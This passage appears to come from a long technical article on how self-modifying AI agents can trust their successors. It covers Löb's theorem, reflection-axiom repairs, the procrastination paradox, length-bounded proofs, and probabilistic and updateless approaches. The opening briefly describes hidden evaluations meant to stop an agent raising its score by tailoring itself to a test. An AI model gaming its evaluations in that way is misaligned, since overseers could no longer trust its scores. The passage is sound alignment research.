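
Later systems have scored much higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a result of 78.3% on the 60 tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot, though with a different language model, so the search method may not explain the whole gain. It also describes a system called AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation that is hidden from the agent. This makes it harder for an agent to raise its score by tailoring itself to the test.

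## What goes wrong when trust in one's own proofs is added as an axiom?

The reactor's controller could not approve its successor because T does not prove line 3 of the argument, "if T proves that an action is acceptable, then it is". The engineers believe line 3, so they might add it as an axiom in one of several ways. Two of the repairs below lead to contradictions, a third gives consistent theories with false theorems, and two give sound theories but allow the controller less trust than the engineers wanted.

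Here, one theory *trusts* another if it proves the other's reflection schema, which consists of all sentences of the form "if the other theory proves φ, then φ".

### A theory that trusts itself

If the engineers add T's reflection schema to T, they get a stronger theory that includes the reflection schema for T but not for itself. For a controller to approve a successor with exactly its own axioms, those axioms have to refer to the theory that contains them. Gödel's technique lets the engineers define such a theory, V, which consists of Peano arithmetic (PA) and every sentence of the form "if V proves φ, then φ".

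By Löb's theorem, V proves every φ and is therefore inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show that an axiom of this kind lets an agent justify rewriting itself, but also makes the theory contradictory. The controller would find a proof that its successor is acceptable, and a proof checker would accept it, but the controller could find an equally valid proof that opening every valve is acceptable. An engineer who saw only that the agent could justify rewriting itself would think the repair had worked.

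Asking for less trust does not help. If V's only extra axiom is "V is consistent", V is still inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem.

### An endless sequence of theories

The engineers could avoid self-reference by giving each agent a different theory. Let S₀ be PA with trust in S₁, let S₁ be PA with trust in S₂, and so on without end. An agent that reasons in S₀ builds one that reasons in S₁, which builds one that reasons in S₂.

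All these theories are inconsistent. Let X be the sentence "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent".

1. Every S*ₙ* proves X, because it proves that S*ₙ*₊₁ is consistent. PA can verify this for all *n* at once from the definition.
2. PA + X proves its own consistency. By X, some S*ₙ* is consistent, and this S*ₙ* contains PA and proves X, so PA + X is consistent.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + X is inconsistent.
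4. Every S*ₙ* proves everything that PA + X proves, so every S*ₙ* is inconsistent.

The derivation uses only the fact that each theory proves the next one consistent. The theories would therefore still be inconsistent if each had "the next theory is consistent" as its only extra axiom.

Stiennon reaches the same result another way in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, a write-up of work by Will Sawin. The definition of the sequence is circular because it defines each theory in terms of the next, without end. Sawin and Benja Fallenstein showed that circular definitions of this sort have only one solution, meaning that PA proves any two solutions equivalent. The definition is satisfied if every theory in the sequence proves every sentence, because a theory that trusts one that proves everything must itself prove everything. So this is the only solution.

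### Herreshoff's guarded sequence

Marcello Herreshoff kept the endless sequence consistent by making the trust conditional. In his version, H*ₙ* is PA plus, for each φ, the axiom "if *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF and H*ₙ*₊₁ proves φ, then φ". The logician Albert Visser had devised a very similar construction by 1988.

For any particular *n*, a computer can check whether *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, the answer is always no, and H*ₙ* can reproduce the calculation, so every H*ₙ* trusts H*ₙ*₊₁. But PA cannot prove that the answer is no for every *n*, since that would prove ZF consistent. Line 1 of the derivation above therefore fails.

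To see that H₀ is consistent, first suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let *n* be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The condition in H*ₙ* is then false, so the extra axioms of H*ₙ* have no effect and the theory is equivalent to PA. H*ₙ*₋₁ is therefore PA with trust in PA. Adding trust in the previous theory *n* times gives H₀. All these theories are true of the natural numbers, so H₀ is consistent.

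ZF can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then H₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if H₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If H₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove this by calculation and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, H₀ is too. H₁ is then also consistent, because H₀ proves that it is, and a consistent theory proves no false safety property. The same argument applies to H₂ and each later theory in the sequence.

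Even so, every theory in the sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent (claim Y). Suppose PA proves Y. Every H*ₙ* contains PA, so it proves that H*ₙ*₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent. The proof in H*ₙ* then has two cases. If *n* codes a contradiction in ZF, then ZF is inconsistent. If it does not, the trust axiom applies to what H*ₙ*₊₁ proves, so ZF is again inconsistent. Every H*ₙ* therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent, so Y holds. PA can formalise this argument, so it proves "if PA proves Y, then Y", and by Löb's theorem it proves Y.

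If ZF is consistent, each H*ₙ* is consistent but unsound, like U, the earlier system that proves PA inconsistent. An agent reasoning in H*ₙ* will never prove a false safety property, but it may be wrong about whether something will eventually happen.

### The procrastination paradox

Suppose that the agents want somebody to press a button, and it does not matter when. At each step, one agent either presses the button or leaves it to its successor. Agent *n* reasons in H*ₙ* and presses the button unless it finds a proof in H*ₙ* that some later agent will do so. Agent 0 can reason as follows:

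1. Agent 1 will press the button unless it has a proof in H₁ that a later agent will.
2. If agent 1 has such a proof, a later agent will press the button, because H₀ trusts H₁.
3. Either way, some agent after agent 0 will press the button.

Agent 0 therefore doesn't press the button. Agent 1 can reason the same way about agent 2, and so on, so nobody ever presses the button even though every agent has a proof that somebody will.

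Yudkowsky described this problem in 2013 as the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument requires only that each agent has enough trust in its successor's reasoning, regardless of how the agents work.

The false conclusion, "some later agent presses the button", is a liveness claim. It could not have been a safety property, because these theories are consistent and so prove no false safety properties. But a consistent theory can prove a false claim that something will eventually happen, because no finite number of steps without the event refutes it. In every model of H₀ some agent does press the button, but only at a non-standard step.

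A deadline solves the problem. A finite calculation can settle whether somebody presses the button by step 10, so a consistent theory proves that somebody does only if it is true. If nobody has pressed the button before step 10, agent 10 cannot find a proof that would let it wait.

An agent that reasons in ZFC avoids the paradox because ZFC does not prove its own reflection schema. The agent can't complete line 2, so it can't use this argument to prove that waiting is acceptable, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares see this as an upside of the Löbian obstacle and warn that a good solution must not bring the paradox back.

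Schmidhuber's Gödel machine adopts a rewrite only after proving that it is better than carrying on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares argue that, without trust in its own proofs, the machine cannot prove any rewrite to be strictly better. It cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, and if they were, the unchanged machine could prove any rewrite useful and might happen to adopt the best possible one.

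The paradox needs an endless line of agents and a goal that is worth as much after a trillion years as today. If there can be at most a million agents, the last one has no successor to leave the button to, so somebody presses it. Real projects also have deadlines, or at least lose value through delay. The practical danger is therefore doubtful. The paradox is more useful as a warning about theories, because three lines of seemingly good reasoning lead from consistent axioms to a false conclusion.

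### Safety for an unspecified number of steps

Fallenstein's parametric theory, Tκ, lets an agent approve a successor with exactly the same axioms. It adds to PA a symbol κ, which stands for some natural number that no axiom specifies. For each formula φ(κ), it has this trust axiom:

> If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

An agent that uses Tκ acts only after proving that nothing bad will happen in the next κ steps. Its successor follows the same rule. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. If κ is above 0, the successor will act only on a proof that nothing bad will happen in the κ steps after it takes over. The parent can then use the trust axiom to conclude that nothing bad will happen in the first κ − 1 of those steps. It proves directly that the one step before the handover is safe, which makes κ safe steps in all.

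If PA is sound, Tκ is sound whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the trust axioms are true because their condition "κ > 0" fails, so everything Tκ proves is true for κ = 0. If κ is 1, the trust axioms mean that everything Tκ proves is true for κ = 0, which we have just shown. The axioms are therefore true in this case too, and so everything Tκ proves is true for κ = 1. By induction, the same holds for every number.

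The theory escapes Löb's theorem only because κ might be 0. The sentence 0 = 1 does not contain κ, so the trust axiom applied to it amounts to "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". If Tκ also proved "κ > 0", it would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. The engineers therefore cannot tell the agent even that κ is at least 1. They can, however, use the soundness argument themselves to conclude that a proof in Tκ that nothing bad will happen in the next κ steps is correct for every value of κ, so nothing bad will ever happen. The agent cannot draw that conclusion in general within Tκ.

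The button causes no trouble either. To leave it alone, an agent would have to prove that somebody will press it within κ steps. That is false if κ is 0, so no such proof exists and the first agent presses the button.

*Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, reports Yudkowsky's objection that the agent can trust future versions of itself only because they are in the future. In effect, the agent still wants each successor to differ from itself, and the passage of time happens to supply the difference.

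### A sequence of sound theories

Another repair keeps Herreshoff's condition but asks for less trust. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes joint work with Paul Christiano from December 2013. Each theory F*ₙ* is PA with one extra axiom:

> If *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then F*ₙ*₊₁ is consistent.

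The argument for H₀ also shows that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. They are therefore sound, because the only axiom that F*ₙ* adds to PA states that F*ₙ*₊₁ is consistent under a certain condition, and F*ₙ*₊₁ is consistent. Herreshoff's axioms instead stated that everything the next theory proved was true, which was false.

Each F*ₙ* can check its condition by calculation, so it proves that F*ₙ*₊₁ is consistent. An agent using F*ₙ* can therefore trust F*ₙ*₊₁ about safety properties, but not about liveness. An agent with the goal "do not destroy the world" can approve an endless sequence of successors, as long as a bounded calculation can decide whether the world has been destroyed by any given time.

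The chains of weaker successors in the previous section had to end because each step lowered the theory's strength as measured by ordinals. Here each theory also proves slightly less than the one before it, since F*ₙ* proves that F*ₙ*₊₁ is consistent, which F*ₙ*₊₁ cannot prove itself. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on, all the theories have the same strength as measured by ordinals, and conjectures that this is true from the start.

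Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise a total reward, as long as later rewards count for less and the weights have a finite sum. The agent has to prove that a rewrite will earn at least as much as its default action. The rewrite does so exactly when, for every pair of time limits, its rewards up to the first limit, plus the most it could still earn afterwards, are at least the default's rewards up to the second. If the rewards and weights are computable fractions and the total weight is known, a calculation can check each pair, so this condition is a safety property. With these weights, pressing the button tomorrow is worth less than pressing it today, so no agent can prove that waiting is just as good.

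The table compares the repairs, assuming that ZFC and PA are sound.

| Repair | Consistent? | Sound? | What the agent can approve | What happens to the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theory that trusts itself | No | No | Anything | The agent can justify any action |
| Endless sequence, no condition | No | No | Anything | The agents can justify any action |
| Herreshoff's sequence | Yes | No | A successor that uses the next theory, for any goal | Nobody presses it |
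| Tκ | Yes | Yes | An exact copy, for an unspecified number of steps | The first agent presses it |
| Fallenstein's sequence | Yes | Yes | A successor that uses the next theory, for safety goals | Some agent presses it |

### Which sequences can exist?

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) describes two earlier results by Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. The first is that a program can list an endless sequence of sound theories that contain PA, each of which proves the next consistent. The second is that if PA itself proves that every theory in the sequence proves the next consistent, the theories cannot be consistent. Fallenstein's sequence is an example of the first result, and the unguarded sequence S₀, S₁, S₂ falls under the second.

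The answer changes when each theory has to guarantee more about the next. A theory is *1-consistent* if adding any true Π1 sentence to it never creates a contradiction. The theories here are 1-consistent exactly when every claim they prove of the form "for every input, some step reaches the goal" is true. A theory is *2-consistent* if the same holds for any true Π2 sentence. A 2-consistent theory also never proves a false claim of the form "from some step on, every step is fine". An engineer might want to prove a claim of this form about a reactor whose temperature must eventually enter the safe range and stay there.

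*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) records that a program can list an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent. Agents that used such a sequence could trust their successors even about liveness. The procrastination paradox does not contradict this. If the first agent waits only because it has a proof that somebody will press the button, that proof is correct, so at least one agent in the line must fail to find a proof that would let it wait.

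Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) proved in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* that no such sequence exists if each theory must prove the next 2-consistent. Their argument resembles the four-line derivation, except that PA no longer has to prove that each theory proves the next consistent. The fact that each theory proves the next 2-consistent is itself a Π2 sentence, "for every *n* there is a proof", and it is true. Since the first theory is 2-consistent, adding this sentence to it creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory also proves that the second theory is 2-consistent, so the claim that such a sequence exists, starting from the second theory, is consistent. A weak arithmetic can carry out this reasoning. If we add "such a sequence exists" to that arithmetic, the result proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem the added sentence must be refutable.

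The proof assumes that a program can list the sequence. Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov each asked whether a more complicated sequence could exist, such as one a computer could produce if it could look up whether any given program halts. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence. The formula can specify which sentences are axioms of each theory, or pick out, for each theory, a program that lists its axioms.

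| Each theory is, and proves the next to be | Every theory contains | How the sequence is given | Can it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | PA | By a program, and PA proves that each theory proves the next consistent | No |
| Consistent | PA | By a program | Yes, even with sound theories |
| 1-consistent | Elementary arithmetic | By a program | Yes |
| 2-consistent | BΣ1 | By a program | No |
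| 2-consistent | BΣ2 | By a Π1 formula for the axioms | Yes |
| 2-consistent | BΣ1 | By a Σ2 formula for the programs | No |
| 2-consistent | BΣ2 | By a Π2 formula for the programs | Yes |

Elementary arithmetic, BΣ1 and BΣ2 are much weaker than PA. In the rows about formulas, each theory must also prove that the formula picks out something for the next position. The two positive results in those rows hold over any sound theory that contains BΣ2 and has axioms a program can list.

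Herreshoff's theories do not contradict the fourth row, even though each of them proves that the next is 2-consistent and a program can list them. The row excludes only sequences in which these guarantees are true, and Herreshoff's theories are not even 1-consistent.

Engineers can build only what a program can list, so for them the limit lies between ordinary liveness and claims that a system will eventually settle permanently. Łełyk and Walsh note that the known constructions of the possible sequences rely on self-reference or other special tricks, like the condition about contradictions in ZFC. According to Pakhomov and Walsh, it is well known that the theories mathematicians actually use never form an endless descending sequence of this kind. For a stronger guarantee, about claims that begin "for every set of numbers", they proved that no such sequence exists, whether or not a program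 can list it.

### Copies and notebooks

*Vingean Reflection* lists some ordinary tasks that remain difficult even with the sound repairs. Suppose an agent faces a hard decision and sees a copy of itself take an action in the same situation. The agent knows that the copy acts only on proofs, so it could save effort by taking the same action. But an agent that reasons in F₀ trusts proofs in F₁, not the copy's proofs in F₀. With Tκ, the copy has proved that the action is safe for κ steps, but the trust axiom guarantees the agent only κ − 1 steps of safety, and its decision requires κ.

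One reader objected that agents should not be able to trust copies in this way. If somebody told such an agent that it was about to take a certain action, it could conclude that the action was safe, since it takes only safe actions, and then take it. This would work for any action. The notes now assume that the copy made its decision without imitating anybody.

The same problem arises when an agent relies on its own past proofs. Suppose an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes the theorem in a notebook and finds the note a week later. It can infer that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true, so it has to find the proof again. Weaver's remedy, which lets an agent act on "T proves A" as well as on A, helps here if it also covers "T proves that T proves A" and so on. It does not help with the copy, because the agent cannot tell how many layers of "T proves" the copy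 relied on.

An agent with a strict safety goal may also conclude that it should shut itself down, because it cannot prove that it will remain safe. In Herreshoff's and Fallenstein's sequences, the agent can avoid this by replacing itself with a version that uses the next theory each time it re-examines its own code. With Tκ, it can keep running unchanged.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and game theorists often use axioms about knowledge or belief, instead of proof, to describe agents. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the most common of these logics have the same flaw as V. S5, for example, has the axiom "if the agent knows φ, then φ", which has the same form as the reflection schema. It also has a rule that the agent knows every theorem of the logic.

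The axiom lets us apply the reasoning of Curry's paradox to the sentence "if the agent knows this sentence, then the tank is full". Suppose the agent knows the sentence. Then by the axiom the sentence is true, so the tank is full. This proves the sentence, so by the rule the agent knows it, and the tank is full. The same reasoning, with "empty" in place of "full", proves that the tank is empty.

Ahrenbach's own derivation uses Löb's theorem and the principle that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. He applies it to S5, to Jaakko Hintikka's logic S4, to a system by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann that combines knowledge and belief, and to KD45, the usual logic of belief. KD45 allows false beliefs, but it has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Because the "if" part is therefore false, it is a theorem that if the agent believes a contradiction, the contradiction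 is true. The agent believes this conditional, as it believes every theorem. By Löb's theorem for belief, the agent then believes a contradiction, which the axiom rules out.

Defenders of these logics can reply that the logics contain no such sentences. Their formulas consist of simple statements joined by words such as "and", "not" and "the agent knows that", and no formula built this way has to be equivalent to a statement about the agent's knowledge of that formula. The logics, as usually defined, are consistent. Ahrenbach answers that people can reason about self-referential sentences, so a logic without them is unsuitable for human-like agents. He adds that researchers already use a self-referential notion, common knowledge, in which everybody knows a fact and also knows that it is common knowledge. This example is weak because adding common knowledge to the standard logics leaves them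 consistent. The sentence about the tank is different because its own "if" clause refers to knowledge of the sentence.

Ahrenbach's proposed logics drop the principle that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it, along with the corresponding principle for belief. Instead, they require that an agent who believes φ does not rule out knowing φ. Löb's theorem is then no longer derivable. But both logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true and the rule that it knows every theorem. The argument about the tank uses only these two, so it still yields a contradiction once self-referential sentences are allowed.

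Engineers can exclude such sentences if they express "the agent knows that" as a separate operator, like "not", because they can then leave self-reference out of the language. They can't if they express it as a formula about the code numbers of sentences, as □ is, because arithmetic is then enough to construct the self-referential sentence.

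## Do probabilities or size limits make self-trust possible?

The repairs in the previous section kept ordinary arithmetic and changed the axioms about trust. The engineers could instead give the controller a weaker arithmetic, let it trust only proofs up to a certain length, or let it act on probabilities. With a weaker arithmetic or a length limit, the controller can still get guarantees that cover every case within the limit. With probabilities, it can trust its later decisions more freely, but the guarantees are then about expected value and don't rule out an occasional disaster.

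### Arithmetic in which the numbers might run out

The logician Stephen Kleene described adding this axiom to a theory: "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from this theory together with this sentence". As with V in the previous section, the enlarged theory is usually inconsistent. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, constructed consistent theories that include such an axiom.

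Gödel's second theorem depends on T proving that certain long proofs exist. For example, T has to prove that a proof of A → B and a proof of A can be joined into a proof of B. The code of the joined proof has about as many digits as the two original codes together. Multiplying two numbers produces a number of about that length, but adding them produces a number at most one digit longer than the longer of the two. So a theory that cannot prove that every two numbers have a product cannot prove that the joined proof always exists. Löb's argument needs this step and also □A → □□A, which such a theory cannot prove either, since the proof of □A is longer than the proof of A that it describes.

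Willard's theories use functions such as subtraction, division and logarithm, whose results are never larger than their inputs. They can still describe multiplication, for instance by stating that *z* divided by *x* is *y* with no remainder. But they have no axiom that such a *z* exists for every *x* and *y*, and they cannot rule out that the numbers end before reaching it.

How much a theory must give up depends on the kind of proof it makes claims about. In a semantic tableau, the prover assumes the claim is false, breaks this assumption into simpler parts and looks for a contradiction in every branch, without using lemmas. Ordinary proofs, which logicians call Hilbert proofs, can use lemmas. Any claim with an ordinary proof also has one without lemmas, but Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, notes that removing the lemmas can lengthen a proof enormously. A weak theory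 may therefore be able to prove that no tableau ends in a contradiction but unable to prove the same about ordinary proofs.

Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, classifies theories by which operations they assume always yield a number:

| Operations that always yield a number, by axiom | Can the theory prove that its tableaux are consistent? | Can it prove that its ordinary proofs are consistent? |
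|---|---|---|
| Adding one, addition and multiplication | No | No |
| Adding one and addition | Some theories can | No |
| None of these | Some theories can | Some theories can |

The negative answers apply to consistent theories that treat the operations in the usual way. Pudlák and Robert Solovay showed why dropping multiplication is not enough for ordinary proofs. If a theory proves that every number has a successor, it can define a smaller range of numbers where the missing operations work, and Gödel's argument applies there.

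These theories are weak in only one respect. For any consistent theory that extends Peano arithmetic (PA), Willard constructs a self-verifying theory that proves every safety property the first theory proves, rewritten with subtraction and division. Each rewritten property is equivalent to the original over the natural numbers, but the self-verifying theory cannot prove this equivalence.

A controller that reasons in such a theory still cannot prove line 3 ("if the theory proves that an action is acceptable, then it is") for its successor. T can prove that if it is consistent, every safety property it proves is true, because T can turn any counterexample into a refutation. Willard's theories cannot prove that the refutation exists. Willard shows that if such a theory is consistent and proves all of PA's safety properties in rewritten form, it cannot prove every instance of "if this theory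 proves φ, then φ" where φ is a safety property.

The theory can prove a limited version of self-trust. In the variant without addition or successor axioms, a number is *tangible* if at least two larger numbers exist. The theory proves that if it proves "every step is fine", then every step up to any tangible number is fine. Every natural number is tangible, and the theory can prove this of any particular one, such as a billion, but it cannot prove that all numbers are tangible. For claims of the form "some step reaches the goal", the theory proves the full statement that if it proves the claim, then the claim is true.

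Someone who doubts the theory learns nothing from its proof of its own consistency, because the proof only repeats an axiom. The reason to believe the axiom is Willard's consistency proof, which uses stronger assumptions. Willard compares the axiom to an instinctive faith in one's own consistency and says such faith is less than a full proof.

### Trusting proofs up to a certain length

A controller that will run for ten years will never read a proof that takes a century to read, so it may not require a guarantee that T is consistent in general. Let Con(T, *n*) be the claim that no text of at most *n* characters is a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If T is consistent, it can prove Con(T, *n*) for any particular *n* by checking every such text, but that proof would be far too long to write out.

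In 1986 Pudlák found a much shorter proof. For PA, the set theory ZF and many other theories, its length is at most a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Like Artemov's selector proof, this proof in T uses a formula that defines truth up to a certain complexity. That is enough because a text of *n* characters contains only formulas of limited complexity.

The same truth formulas let T prove "if φ has a proof of at most *n* characters, then φ". The parent can therefore establish line 3 for a successor that never acts on a longer proof. This works for liveness goals as well as safety goals, and the successor can use the same axioms as the parent.

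The drawback is that the parent's own proof gets longer as *n* grows. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that proofs of Con(T, *n*) have at least *n*^ε characters for some ε above 0. The argument uses the sentence "this sentence has no proof in T of at most *n* characters". If T is consistent, the sentence is true and all its proofs are longer than *n* characters. T can derive it from Con(T, *n*) in few steps, so the proof of Con(T, *n*) cannot be very short either. Pudlák later found tighter bounds for proofs that may name an object once they have shown it exists. For many theories with finitely many axioms, the shortest such proof has between *n*/(log *n*)² and *n* characters, up to constant factors.

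Suppose the parent's proof has to be ten times as long as the proofs it covers. A parent that can handle proofs of up to a billion characters could approve a successor limited to 100 million, which could approve one limited to 10 million. After nine replacements, the limit would be a single character. The agents all keep the same axioms, but each successor can use fewer of their consequences than its parent could.

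Friedman's bound gives another proof of Gödel's second theorem, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. If T proved Con(T), it could prove Con(T, *n*) by substituting a particular *n*. This would lengthen the proof by little more than the number of digits in *n*, which is only ten for a billion. For large *n*, the resulting proof would be shorter than Friedman's bound allows.

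A proof of Con(T, *n*) in T should not reassure someone who doubts T, but a proof in a weaker and more trusted system might. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic who considers only proofs short enough to write down. A proof of Con(PA, *n*) for a huge *n*, using principles she accepts, could convince her that searching for a contradiction in PA is pointless. But Pudlák and others conjecture that, in sufficiently weak systems, the length of these proofs grows faster than any polynomial in *n*. If so, she would have to read a proof much longer than any contradiction it rules out. A proof of this conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, that is, that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

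Length limits can even let a parent approve a slightly stronger successor. Pudlák reports a theorem by Pavel Hrubeš that, for many theories S, there is a true safety property that S cannot prove, but S has polynomial-length proofs that adding this property as an axiom allows no proof of a contradiction in up to *n* characters. This probably does not extend to much stronger successors. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Pudlák conjectures that T has no such proofs for T with Con(T) as an added axiom.

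### Löb's theorem with a length limit

T's proof of "if φ has a proof of at most *n* characters, then φ" gets longer as *n* grows. An agent might want one short argument that covers every *n*, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that Löb's theorem then applies again.

Let p(*k*) be a claim about a program that can search through proofs of up to *k* characters. Suppose that T proves, for all *k* at once:

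> If p(*k*) has a proof of at most f(*k*) characters, then p(*k*).

Critch proves that p(*k*) then holds for every *k* above some threshold, and that T proves this. The limit f(*k*) only has to grow fast enough. With an efficient proof checker, growing faster than the number of digits in *k* should be enough.

The proof follows the eleven lines of Löb's theorem but also counts characters. It uses a sentence S(*k*) equivalent to "if S(*k*) has a proof of at most g(*k*) characters, then p(*k*)", where g(*k*) is smaller than f(*k*) but grows faster than the number of digits in *k*. Joining two proofs adds their lengths and a constant. Describing a proof inside T makes it longer by an amount that depends on the coding. For large *k*, these steps fit within f(*k*) characters, so T can use the assumption to prove S(*k*) for every large *k*. That general proof has a fixed length, and applying it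 to a particular *k* only requires writing out the digits of *k*. S(*k*) therefore has a proof of at most g(*k*) characters, and p(*k*) follows.

Suppose a programmer gives the reactor's controller the rule "open the relief valve if you find a proof of at most *k* characters that you will open it". The rule guarantees that if such a proof exists, the controller opens the valve. By Critch's theorem, if *k* is large enough, the controller finds such a proof and opens the valve whatever the pressure in the tank, even though it seems that the search would fail.

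Critch's own example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The players are programs that can read each other's code. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots both cooperate when *k* is large. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. They usually guessed that each program would wait for the other until time ran out. Programs with different code also cooperate with each other, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will and searches through long enough proofs.

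A limit on resources therefore doesn't avoid the problem posed by Löb's theorem. The parent can either cover one fixed limit, using a proof that gets longer as the limit increases, or look for a short argument that covers every limit. If it finds such an argument for a claim p(*k*), T already proves p(*k*) for all large *k*.

### A system that roughly knows its own probabilities

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing proof with probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), explains that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain a predicate for its own truths, but it can contain a symbol P for the probabilities that the system assigns to its sentences.

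Knowing your own probabilities exactly would lead to a contradiction. Consider the sentence W, "you assign W a probability of less than 30%". If you assign it 20% and know this, you know that W is true, so you should assign it 100%. If you assign it 30% or more and know this, you know that W is false, so you should assign it 0%.

The 2013 principle requires slightly less. If the probability of φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the system is certain that it does:

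> If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

If the system assigned W less than 30%, the principle would make it certain of this and therefore certain of W, which is a contradiction. If it assigned W more than 30%, it would be certain of that too and would assign W a probability of 0, which is also a contradiction. So it assigns W exactly 30%. The principle never makes it certain of the exact figure, because 30% is not strictly below or above 30%. It is certain that its probability for W lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but it gives a 30% chance that the figure is slightly below 30% and a 70% chance that it is not.

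A fixed-point theorem shows that probabilities of this kind exist for all sentences at once, but it doesn't give a way to compute them. Yudkowsky announced the result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* and added that nobody had yet shown how a self-modifying agent could use it to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

The system must also assign probability 0 to the claim that its probabilities are coherent (meaning that they obey the usual laws) *and* satisfy a version of the principle stated inside the system, as the post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves. It can still satisfy the principle and be certain of coherence alone. This limit matters for an agent that has to judge a successor of the same design.

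One reader of the announcement found a case in which such probabilities could lead to a bad decision. Let G be the sentence "you assign G a probability of less than 10%", which must have a probability of exactly 10%. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, so it seems to be worth $9. Option B pays $5. If an agent is certain that it will choose B, the principle places no useful limit on the probability it assigns to G given that it chooses A. If that probability is above 50%, option A looks worse than B, so the agent chooses B as expected.

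### Trust in later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that can be computed, at least in principle. This system, called a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it processes more proofs. Its probabilities serve as prices for bets, and no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited amount.

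A logical inductor's probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above 95%, is at least about 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for φ is low. It treats the later increase as a sign that there was a good reason for it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the related property that a logical inductor does not expect its later probabilities to be too high or too low on average.

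This trust also has limited precision. An example is the sentence "my later self will assign this sentence a probability below 50%". Given that the later probability is exactly 50%, the inductor assigns the sentence a very low probability, because the sentence is then false. Given only that the later probability is extremely close to 50%, it assigns roughly 50%. The inductor can therefore recognise that its later self will be wrong about a paradox and still trust that later self in general.

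A controller that used a logical inductor would not need to prove line 3. It could give a new valve setting a 95% chance of being safe because its later self, after more computation, would do so. But it would also accept that about one in twenty such settings might be unsafe. The theorems describe long-run behavior and do not establish how soon the probabilities become reliable, and early on the probabilities can be almost anything.

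### Agents that maximise expected utility

An agent's trust in its later beliefs does not determine whether it will leave its later decisions alone, a question Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study in *Understanding Trust*. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance, and its properties "tile" if this trust preserves them over time. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning.

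Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the response to an observation that has the highest expected utility according to its beliefs before the observation. Agents using UDT 1.1 choose their responses to all possible observations at once, while agents using UDT 1.0 choose each response separately.

For UDT 1.1, one fairness assumption is enough to show that self-modification never brings an advantage. The assumption is that two policies have the same expected utility if they lead to the same outward behaviour, and any policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same way without it. But a UDT 1.1 agent has already chosen every response, so it has no later decisions to trust. This violates the requirement that the parent should not have to predict its successor's actions.

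UDT 1.0 leaves decisions for later, but those decisions may not be coordinated. Suppose an agent chooses a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. Such an agent might want to modify itself to always choose green. Demski and colleagues first exclude these cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of its actions, taken separately, is at least as good as the agent's corresponding action. They find the resulting theorem unsatisfying because it nearly assumes that the agent's decisions are good.

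Their main theorem uses five more detailed assumptions:

- **Fairness:** forcing a later action is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then taking it anyway.
- **Limited modification:** each modification fixes one response to one other observation and cannot force further modifications.
- **Faith in the later choice:** if the agent later picks its part of the best joint plan, it expects at least the value of the best plan it could name now.
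- **Coordination:** the agent is certain that the action it will find best later is also the one that the best joint plan requires.
- **Self-knowledge:** the agent is certain that it will choose by maximising expected utility, though it need not know which action it will choose.

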